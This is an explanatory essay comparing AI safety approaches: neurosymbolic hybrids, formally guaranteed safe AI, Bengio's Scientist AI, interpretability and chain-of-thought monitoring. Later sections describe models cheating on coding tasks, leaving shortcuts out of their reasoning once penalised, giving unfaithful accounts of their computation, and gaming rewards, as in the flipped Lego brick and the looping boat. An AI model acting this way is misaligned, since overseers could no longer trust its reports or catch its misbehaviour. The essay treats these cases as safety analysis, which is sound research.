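| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

The energy figures for π0 leave out its original training, which also prepared it for other tasks. Even so, adapting π0 to this one game took about 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid.

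The success rates are weaker evidence for symbolic planning than they seem. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each of π0's moves succeeds independently 87 per cent of the time, it will complete all seven 38 per cent of the time, close to its actual rate of 34 per cent. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 93 per cent, close to its actual 95 per cent. Better control of the arm could therefore explain nearly all of the difference with three blocks. Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to inaccurate movements, and giving it a perfect plan did not solve the problem.

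The four-block game is better evidence of a difference in how the systems generalise. None of them had been trained on one. Both versions of π0 tended to start as if there were three blocks, moving the first block to the wrong platform. The version with a perfect plan did this even though its instructions named the right platform. The hybrid's planner, however, could apply the same rules to any number of blocks.

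The test is very narrow, with exact rules, a handful of objects and no people nearby. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a broader one, in which a neural network looked for the few facts relevant to a household task and a planner then chose the actions. Across networks of different sizes, this hybrid completed 90 to 99.5 per cent of tasks in two simulated homes and did much better than networks that had to handle everything at once. Both studies measured whether the robot finished its task, not whether it avoided doing damage on the way.

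### Has neurosymbolic AI already won?

Gary Marcus thinks Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, already shows that neurosymbolic AI works. Claude Code lets a language model read and edit files, run programs and react to the results. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed to a central component of 3,167 lines in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. Much of the component consists of if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep, which he compares to the classical symbolic AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. He argues that Anthropic turned to explicit rules because language models are too erratic, and that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also counts AlphaProof, and any language model that runs code, as neurosymbolic.

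An obvious reply is that a language model calling tools is not what supporters of neurosymbolic AI proposed. Almost all software contains if-then rules, including the programs that train neural networks, so if containing such rules were enough, AlexNet would be neurosymbolic too. The hybrids Marcus called for in 2020 would do much of their reasoning with explicit knowledge and models of the world. In Claude Code, the language model decides which files to open, what to write and when it has finished, and most of the surrounding code carries out those decisions.

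The leak also can't show how much the rules contribute. In 2025 the SWE-bench team released an agent with only about 100 lines of code at its core. With a leading language model, it solved most of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench benchmark. A proper test would run Claude Code's model with simpler code around it, and a weaker model with Claude Code's rules. Marcus's argument about tools is stronger, because a model that runs a program to add up 10,000 numbers is much more reliable than one that predicts the total.

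The argument is hard to settle partly because the term covers so much. Belle and Marcus themselves call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church".

In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Richard Sutton says that his Bitter Lesson still holds and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The same article describes work by Jiayuan Mao, whose system used a network to recognise objects and symbolic code to answer questions about how they were arranged. By her account, a pure network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many and still reached 92 per cent with a hundredth. Sutton could accept this result, since he agrees that built-in knowledge helps at first, and the pure network reached the same accuracy with more data.

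Sutton's objection applies better to Cyc than to AlphaProof. Lean's checker contains the rules of logic but no methods for finding proofs. AlphaProof learns those itself, and it improves with more computing power, as Sutton recommends.

### What the network still decides

If Claude Code counts as neurosymbolic, the label doesn't guarantee safety. Marcus writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted, and that hybrids are only a starting point. An engineer could read all 486 branches without learning why the language model deleted a file. Blocking the delete command wouldn't be enough either, because the model could write a short program that erased the file another way. The engineer would have to restrict which files any program can change, and that restriction would work equally well whether or not the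 system was called neurosymbolic.

On the stricter definition, Claude Code's mistakes are weak evidence about the hybrids that Marcus first proposed, which nobody has built at a comparable scale. Those systems would do more of their reasoning in a form that people could read. People would still need a way to check that the system's symbol "pedestrian" referred to pedestrians, and this would get harder as the system had to learn more concepts for itself.

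Sutton's view is about what makes AI capable, so it is a weaker objection to symbolic parts whose purpose is to prevent harm. A shield can be worth having even if it makes a system slightly worse at its job. Because it depends only on what the system observes and does, engineers can keep it when they replace the network with a better one. But to build a shield, they have to specify which states are unsafe and predict which actions could lead to them. They can do this for a water tank, but nobody knows how to do it for an assistant that writes software, sends emails and negotiates with strangers.

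## Can safety be built in by mathematical guarantee?

A shield can stop a water tank from overflowing because engineers know how fast the water flows in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Joshua Tenenbaum, wrote the paper, which compares today's AI to early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

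Advocates of mathematical guarantees argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they learn that the car always gives way. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

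### A model, a specification and a verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would link molecular structures to disease, and the specification would require the machine to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The verifier would have to show that the risk from each accepted sequence was below a set limit.

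The guarantee is conditional. It means that if the world behaves as the model describes, the system will meet this specification with at least this probability. How much that is worth depends on all three components, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade from weak to strong:

| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can read | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
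| Specification | Plain English, interpreted by an AI that nobody can read | A formal statement of everything people want, in every context |
| Verifier | Informal tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Under this scheme, developers can still use a huge neural network that nobody understands, as long as its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore more a proposal for what to build around deep learning than an alternative to it, although some of its supporters would also replace parts of the network with ordinary verified code.

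### When the model is wrong

The main weakness of a conditional guarantee is that the condition may be false. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is about one in a thousand.

| | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the risk |
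|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 99% | 1 in a million | 0.00000099 |
| The model is wrong | 1% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 0.00100099 |

The real risk is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the proved limit of one in a million. A better proof would hardly help, because even if the verifier lowered its limit to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand. Halving the 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong would halve the total, but that figure is a judgement about the model, which the verifier can't prove.

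The 10 per cent may also be too low for a capable AI that searches for the most efficient plan the verifier will accept. If the model omits that a solvent is flammable, storing it beside a furnace looks like a safe way to save space. The search can therefore lead the AI to plans that depend on the model's mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar calculation. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.01 per cent, that minimum is 99 per cent for 100 steps, 90 per cent for 1,000 and 37 per cent for 10,000. The actual probability may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They also suggest monitors that detect signs that the model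 is wrong and switch control to a simpler backup system. If monitoring prevented nine in ten of the catastrophes in the second row of the table, the total risk would fall to about one in 10,000.

### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that models of the physical world accurate enough to prove an AI system safe are out of reach. Physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they had one, Dickson wrote, engineers would struggle to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees. For example, an engineer with a complete theory of chemistry would still have to measure what is in a particular patient's blood.

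Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen researchers, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, because he expects much more powerful adversaries and AI much better at mathematics within a decade. In another comment, he called for formal models at every level of a system. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, would have to consider the car's own driving and also hackers who take over several cars to block a road.

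The 2024 paper gives the more practical answer that a model can be vague and still be useful. For example, a car's model can allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, without predicting whether they will step into the road. The verifier must then show that the car can stop in every case, which may make the car too cautious to get down a busy street.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. That is a good reason to think an accurate model could exist, but the model might exist only in the AI's weights, where people can't check it.

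Biology is an especially hard case. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist at Anthropic, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one group of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Engineers could prove that the DNA machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, because that only involves comparing strings of letters. But to prove that it never makes anything dangerous, they would need to know what every possible sequence does in a human body.

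### Writing down what counts as harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, developers would still have to specify what the AI should avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

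A measurable stand-in for harm may stop reflecting harm once an AI optimises for it. Suppose a care home specifies that a robot must keep reported injuries below a certain number. The robot could do this by preventing falls or by making injuries harder to report, and a proof that it will meet the specification doesn't show which it will do.

The paper suggests partial remedies, such as checking an action against several specifications at once. It also requires that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely. A robot told to "keep the risk of injury below one in a million" has no reason to go further once it has done so, whereas a robot told to "minimise injuries" always has a reason to do more, and might keep everyone in bed.

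Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification of what the AI should do, so the difficulty of writing one isn't unique to theirs. That is fair, but people may trust a flawed specification more if it comes with a proof. The proposal is strongest where the specification is simple, as in a computer that nobody can log into without the right password, or an AI chip that works only in certain places.

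### AI-written proofs about software

Software is the most favourable case for mathematical guarantees. The rules of the programming language supply most of the world model, and useful specifications can be short, such as "this program never reads memory it doesn't own". The main obstacle used to be labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

Language models have greatly reduced the labor this work takes. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that they suit it well because, as in AlphaProof, a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, though he still had to manage the project. The start-up Theorem Labs then reported in *lf-lean* that it had produced verified translations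 between two proof languages 350 times faster than people could have by hand. Translation is convenient because the original defines what the translation has to do, so nobody needs to write a new specification for each piece.

Even a proof that takes little effort to produce covers only the property it states. A proof that a photo viewer can't crash with a memory error on any file up to 10 megabytes doesn't cover larger files, and the program could still display the wrong picture. Such proofs also assume that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, reading one row repeatedly and rapidly can change the contents of the next row.

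Still, deep learning has made formal verification of software much cheaper, which removes a large part of one old objection. Dickson pointed out in 2024 that few engineers had used formal verification in previous decades, partly because it was so expensive. Cheaper proofs help much less with the other two components, since a language model can suggest a definition of harm but a proof checker can't determine whether it is the right one.

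### Why a neural network is harder to verify than code

A proof about code that Claude has written doesn't cover Claude itself. A neural network is also a program, but its code only multiplies and adds, and the behaviour people care about depends on billions of weights.

Researchers can prove some properties of networks. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes 2a − b, another computes a + b, and the output is the first minus the second. A simple verifier works out the range of each unit:

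| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2a − b | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| a + b | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Output, from those ranges | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output, exactly | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The output never exceeds 0.3, but the simple method can only prove that it never exceeds 0.5. The method loses accuracy because it ignores that both units depend on the same inputs. With many layers, these losses build up until the ranges are too wide to be useful. Exact methods avoid this, but they can take far too long on large networks.

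The specification is an even bigger problem. "The output stays below 0.5" is a precise statement about numbers, but nobody has written a precise statement about a language model's inputs and outputs that means "it doesn't deceive people".

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and another of the seventeen, suggests replacing the network with code that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described automated software that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His team then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. The proof covers only the code, so users would have to run that instead of the network. Tegmark called it a toy example. Nobody has done this for a language model, whose abilities may not reduce to any program short enough to verify.

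### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to train a neural network to supply the world model. He and his colleagues set out this idea, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). He then founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop it. The main part of Scientist AI is a predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05.

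Scientist AI uses neural networks but trains them differently from the way companies do. Companies first train a language model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that either stage can produce goals nobody asked for, because a model that imitates people can pick up their goals, and a model rewarded for answers people like can acquire the goal of pleasing them. They propose two main changes.

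One approach is to rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025: The Earth is constantly accelerating upward". The predictor must then estimate whether the claim is true and use that estimate to help explain why people say what they do. Bengio and colleagues expect this to reward learning the facts, because a single fact, such as the Earth being round, explains what pilots, textbook writers and satellite engineers all say. They present this as an assumption that experiments should test.

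For hard questions, a second network, the Explainer, generates relevant statements for the predictor to evaluate. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a possible proof, which people could read along with the final probability.

The other change is never to reward the predictor during training for what happens after it answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A forecaster can similarly help make a prediction come true just by stating it.

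Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of the chance that it will fail. If the forecast is 99 per cent, they panic and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing. If it is 5 per cent, they stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate, but under the squared penalty described earlier, the first has an expected penalty of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the second 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Developers who trained a predictor on the results of its own published forecasts would therefore be training it to give the forecast that causes the panic.

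Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor only on a fixed set of past data. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code that people can inspect would pick one, for instance the one that causes the least harm.

The paper also defines this neutrality mathematically, in terms of swapping equally likely futures, for example by switching heads and tails in every future coin toss. A neutral training process must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike, so it can't reward a predictor for making heads come up. In the paper's example, forecasts influence whether a number goes up or down by one at each step. A predictor that was itself neutral could not steer the number to 5 from both sides, because that would favour 5 over −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out many hidden goals, but not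 all.

### Screening an agent's actions

The predictor also checks whether its own answers could cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, then a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so the surrounding code withholds it.

The same method could screen the actions of another AI. Suppose an agent built on a language model proposes to delete a database. The predictor would estimate the chance of harm with and without the deletion, and ordinary code would block the deletion if it raised that chance too much.

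The paper measures the difference in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Some invented figures show how this works:

| Chance of harm if blocked | Chance of harm if allowed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 |

A rule that blocks any action that at least doubles the odds would stop the first two actions but allow the third, even though the third adds ten percentage points of risk and the second adds less than one. In an already dangerous situation, designers would need to set the limit much lower. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true of a car in the fast lane of a motorway, so such a system would need a safe fallback.

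### What LawZero has proved

The July 2026 paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It defines a predictor as dangerous if using it, even with the screening, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no answers.

The argument sorts all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's dangerous share. The theorem is that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

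The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the average across all groups is also at most C × R. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how small C and R are. The paper argues that both are small but doesn't prove it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that could damage the mental health of 100 people, but only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each person. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

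They say that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimates the harm done by flattery might misjudge all 10,000 messages at once. If one predictor in 100 had that blind spot, R would be at least about 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues expect broad errors to lower a predictor's training score and so put it in a different group. But R is the largest share in any group, so one bad group is enough to make the theorem's limit useless. (An appendix develops a version that treats each group separately.)

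The argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards harm, so only a coincidence could make training favour dangerous predictors. This is plausible, and it is the best reason to prefer this design to one trained on people's approval. But nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

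The theorem also defines danger by what an ideal forecaster with the same data would estimate, not by what would really happen. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is poisonous, a predictor that approves it doesn't count as dangerous, which is the world-model problem again. The argument also works only if small risks don't accumulate. If each answer multiplies the odds of harm by 1.1, 50 answers could multiply them by more than 100, even though a rule that blocks an answer only when it at least doubles the odds would allow each one.

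LawZero's announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that under clearly stated conditions the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small, but that this is "not an absolute guarantee". The chance is extremely small only if the conditions include C and R being small, and whether they are small is most of what people would want to know.

There is little experimental evidence so far. The paper contains no experiments, and it lists requirements for separating facts from claims instead of giving a finished method. The experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, and doesn't test Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

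### Does a predictor stay without goals?

A predictor trained on true answers might still not be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches what the system considers most likely. Suppose developers can train a system only on questions whose answers they know. A system that reports its own best estimate and one that reports whatever its trainers would accept would both get perfect training scores. They would differ only on questions the trainers can't answer, which are the ones that matter most.

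Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor must explain its answers in readable statements and give each statement a probability, and that training penalises probabilities that contradict each other. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain information that it can't put into words. Their theorem is meant to cover this case, since a hidden schemer would still have to make many coordinated mistakes. However, the theorem can cover it only if C and R are small.

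*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of failures as AI agents. The objection is most convincing when people use the system's predictions to choose actions. A few lines of code could use it to find which of 1,000 possible emails is most likely to close a sale, send that email, and repeat. If lies make a sale more likely, the combined system will send emails that contain them, even if every prediction is accurate and the predictor has no goals.

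Bengio proposes keeping the goal in the surrounding code, where people can inspect it, and screening every action for harm. That is better than a goal hidden in a network's weights. But the paper explicitly excludes the safety of agents built on the predictor and attempts to trick it, both of which matter for screening. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and an agent can try 50,000 different versions of a harmful plan. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is over 99 per cent. The code would therefore have to limit how often an agent can try again.

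### Can it keep pace with the frontier?

Hatfield-Dodds objected that verified tools could not compete with the general AI they were meant to replace. Bengio has accepted part of that point. He told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the world is demanding and building agents, and that in the short term a predictor without goals could improve the safeguards companies already use to monitor those agents. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* likewise reports that LawZero's immediate aim is to build a tool that attaches to existing models, and that it may build a completely new model later.

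A monitor can be less capable than the agent in some ways, because recognising that a program deletes backups is usually easier than writing the program. But the monitor must understand what the agent is doing, which will get harder as agents produce longer and more original work. It must also be quick and cheap enough for companies to run on millions of actions.

The training plan makes this more difficult. The predictor doesn't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. LawZero would therefore have to train a very large network from scratch on data it had first rewritten. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the data loses no information, so the predictor could in principle do everything a language model does with the same amount of computing, but they haven't tested this. They also suggest retraining an existing language model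 by their method as an experiment, which would be much cheaper but could leave behind some of the imitated goals that the method is supposed to avoid.

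## Would the alternatives have stayed safe once they were powerful?

The alternatives to deep learning look safest in small examples, such as a factory alarm or a water tank. Language models do far more than these small systems, so a fair comparison would need a probabilistic or symbolic system that could do as much. Nobody has built one, but researchers have argued in some detail about what it would be like.

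### A diagram without its words

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that these methods look readable mainly because people label their parts with words. His example is a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season affects how much it rains and how often people run a sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

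Anyone can follow this, but the computer never uses the words. It uses only the arrows and the probabilities that go with them, so it would calculate the same answers if somebody replaced every label with a random string. The same code could also describe something else entirely, such as how well Wentworth sleeps:

| Pavement | Sleep | What the computer uses |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Season | X1 |
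| Rain | Room temperature | X2, which depends on X1 |
| Sprinkler | Exercise | X3, which depends on X1 |
| Wet pavement | Sleep quality | X4, which depends on X2 and X3 |
| Slipperiness | Productivity the next day | X5, which depends on X4 |

For Wentworth, interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. To learn whether a unit in a neural network detects trees, a researcher has to test it on trees and on things that look like trees. A variable called "tree" needs the same test, but people may skip it because of the name. The self-driving car that identified pedestrians as red lights had this problem. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky deep learning is winning, because nobody looks at a table of weights and thinks they understand it.

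### Replies to Wentworth

One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a neural network would be readable too if people chose the meaning of every unit and set the weights by hand. Deep learning is hard to read because a training procedure sets the weights, while people usually write causal diagrams and logic programs themselves. The commenter accepts Wentworth's point about the mathematics, but on this view the comparison depends on whether people could write a powerful system by hand.

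Another commenter argued that structure helps even without labels, because it limits what a system can compute. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a huge graphical model, that would be a great advance, even if they couldn't tell what most of the model's variables meant. Anyone who builds a graphical model directly knows its structure and algorithm from the start, and has fewer places to look for dangerous computation. Wentworth partly accepted this, though he noted that a neural network and a graphical model are both circuits in which each part depends on only a few others.

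Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Wentworth's title was too strong because a probabilistic program may need far fewer parts than a neural network for the same job. A program with 5 unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than a network with 5,000. But Byrnes doubted that this advantage would matter for very capable systems. An engineer checking one number per second would need 5 seconds for 5 numbers and 83 minutes for 5,000. A trillion numbers would take about 32,000 years and a quadrillion about 32 million, so neither system would be readable in practice.

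A researcher who works on probabilistic programming gave examples of large models that people can still understand:

- the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world
- Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image
- GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread

No single person understands everything in a large program, but people built it from parts with known jobs, so an engineer can usually find the part responsible for a mistake. However, names in the code do stop matching what they describe. For example, a variable called "amount paid" may start to include refunds after somebody changes another part of the code. Many ordinary bugs are of this kind.

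### Would a model of the whole world keep its labels?

Byrnes replied that a general-purpose system would need a model of nearly everything. It would have to know that tyres are usually black, that some people disapprove of wearing white after Labor Day, and which inequality to try on a certain type of maths problem. He thinks such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the probabilistic programs researchers have shown to be readable, such as one that generates handwritten characters. People could not write all of it, so the system would have to learn most of it and would create variables that nobody had named.

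Language models could suggest names, as they already do for badly written code. But many useful variables may have no good name. Byrnes asks what English labels anyone would give to the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses in thinking about mathematics, or that Martin Luther King Jr used in writing a speech.

In the same discussion, gwern proposed the rule that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. That is an exaggeration, since the handwriting program and NET-VISA are both useful. Byrnes made the weaker claim that such a model is too simple for artificial general intelligence. Cyc gives his claim some support, because people could trace each of its answers to readable rules, but it never came close to a language model's range.

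Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, similarly argued that simpler methods such as linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, because large ones can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A decision tree with 30 yes-or-no questions on each path can have more than a billion endpoints. An engineer can trace any one decision in a minute or two, which is an advantage over a neural network, but nobody can check all the decisions the tree might make.

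Labels can also mislead people when they are accurate. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. Some invented figures show how:

| | Vaccinated people with flu | Unvaccinated people with flu |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
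| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups. A model that leaves out age would still associate vaccination with more flu, because older people are more likely both to catch flu and to be vaccinated. Although every word in that model would be readable, a doctor who acted on it would do harm.

Readable models do make some errors of this kind easier to catch. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them the lowest priority. Researchers noticed the problem in the 1990s because one system learned explicit rules, and this pattern was among them. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without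 anyone noticing.

Making a model readable takes effort, whatever the method. One user of the probabilistic language Stan says in the discussion *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning* that Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" unless people write them to be understood. Competition would discourage that effort. Another reply to Wentworth distinguished systems whose parts each do a job that people have defined from systems that training optimises as a whole. The second kind usually performs better. A company could also train a fast neural network to imitate its slow but readable planner, which would bring back some of the problems the planner was meant to avoid.

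A powerful probabilistic system would probably be somewhat easier to interpret than a language model. Engineers would know its inference method and could examine some parts separately. But most of its knowledge would be in variables that people would have to interpret after training.

### What people can read in a neural network

Researchers already interpret neural networks this way. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described a way to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, reached an answer. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using millions of "features", many of which each respond to one recognisable idea. They then traced which features influenced which others.

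When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest, because changing them changed the answer as expected. Wentworth says every label needs this kind of test.

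They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One group of features approximated the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as children learn at school, which was not the method it had used.

The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on, and even a short prompt could take a few hours of work. If each one takes two hours, a person working full time could study about 1,000 prompts a year, fewer than chatbots answer every second, and would understand about 250 of them.

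Testing can also miss rare behaviour. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does something catastrophic in fewer than one conversation in a million, testers would need about 3 million conversations without a failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such rates from a model's weights instead of waiting for examples. Suppose a network misbehaves only when 20 independent internal switches are all on, and each is on half the time. Testers who tried 10,000 inputs would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour. Someone who understood the mechanism could calculate the rate as 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, without running the network.

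Real networks don't consist of independent switches, and ARC's plan depends on methods its researchers haven't developed yet. If they succeed, deep learning would have something close to the guarantees that advocates of verified systems want, though as an estimate rather than a proof.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning is a much easier way to look for misbehaviour, and most leading language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers used one language model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could see only the model's actions and final answers. Models sometimes wrote explicitly in their reasoning that they were going to cheat.

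But they don't always mention it. Later that spring, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

Developers who try to train a model not to take shortcuts can make its shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of all shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

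It is easy to see why such a penalty backfires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns 7 points on average and a shortcut earns 10, but a shortcut that the model mentions costs it 5 points:

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 5 |
| Works honestly | 7 |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 10 |

With the penalty, honest work scores higher than a shortcut the model admits to, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still scores highest. Google gave the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning.

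Outsiders may not be able to read the reasoning anyway. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google stopped showing developers the full reasoning of its Gemini models. Developers had used the reasoning to find where an answer went wrong, and some called the change a "massive regression".

An explicit program has a clear advantage over written reasoning, which may not match the computation behind it, because a computer does exactly what the program states. A model could still write a misleading comment in the program, as some did when they cheated on their likelihood scores, but anyone who read the code could find the line they used to cheat. This advantage would remain at a larger scale as long as the program was short enough for people or trustworthy software to check.

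### Planners that take their goals literally

If the alternatives had become powerful, they might also have been more dangerous than language models in some ways. One danger comes from giving a planner an explicit goal, such as a score to maximise.

In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down. In another experiment, a program that played a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

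Both systems were neural networks, so this problem isn't unique to the alternatives. But a neural network has to find a loophole by chance during training, while a planner with a good model of the world can find one by calculation. Suppose both bricks are 1 centimetre tall, so either stacking the red brick or turning it over raises its underside to 1 centimetre. If the arm can stack a brick 70 per cent of the time and turn one over 95 per cent of the time, the expected heights are 0.70 and 0.95 centimetres, so the planner will turn the brick over on its first attempt.

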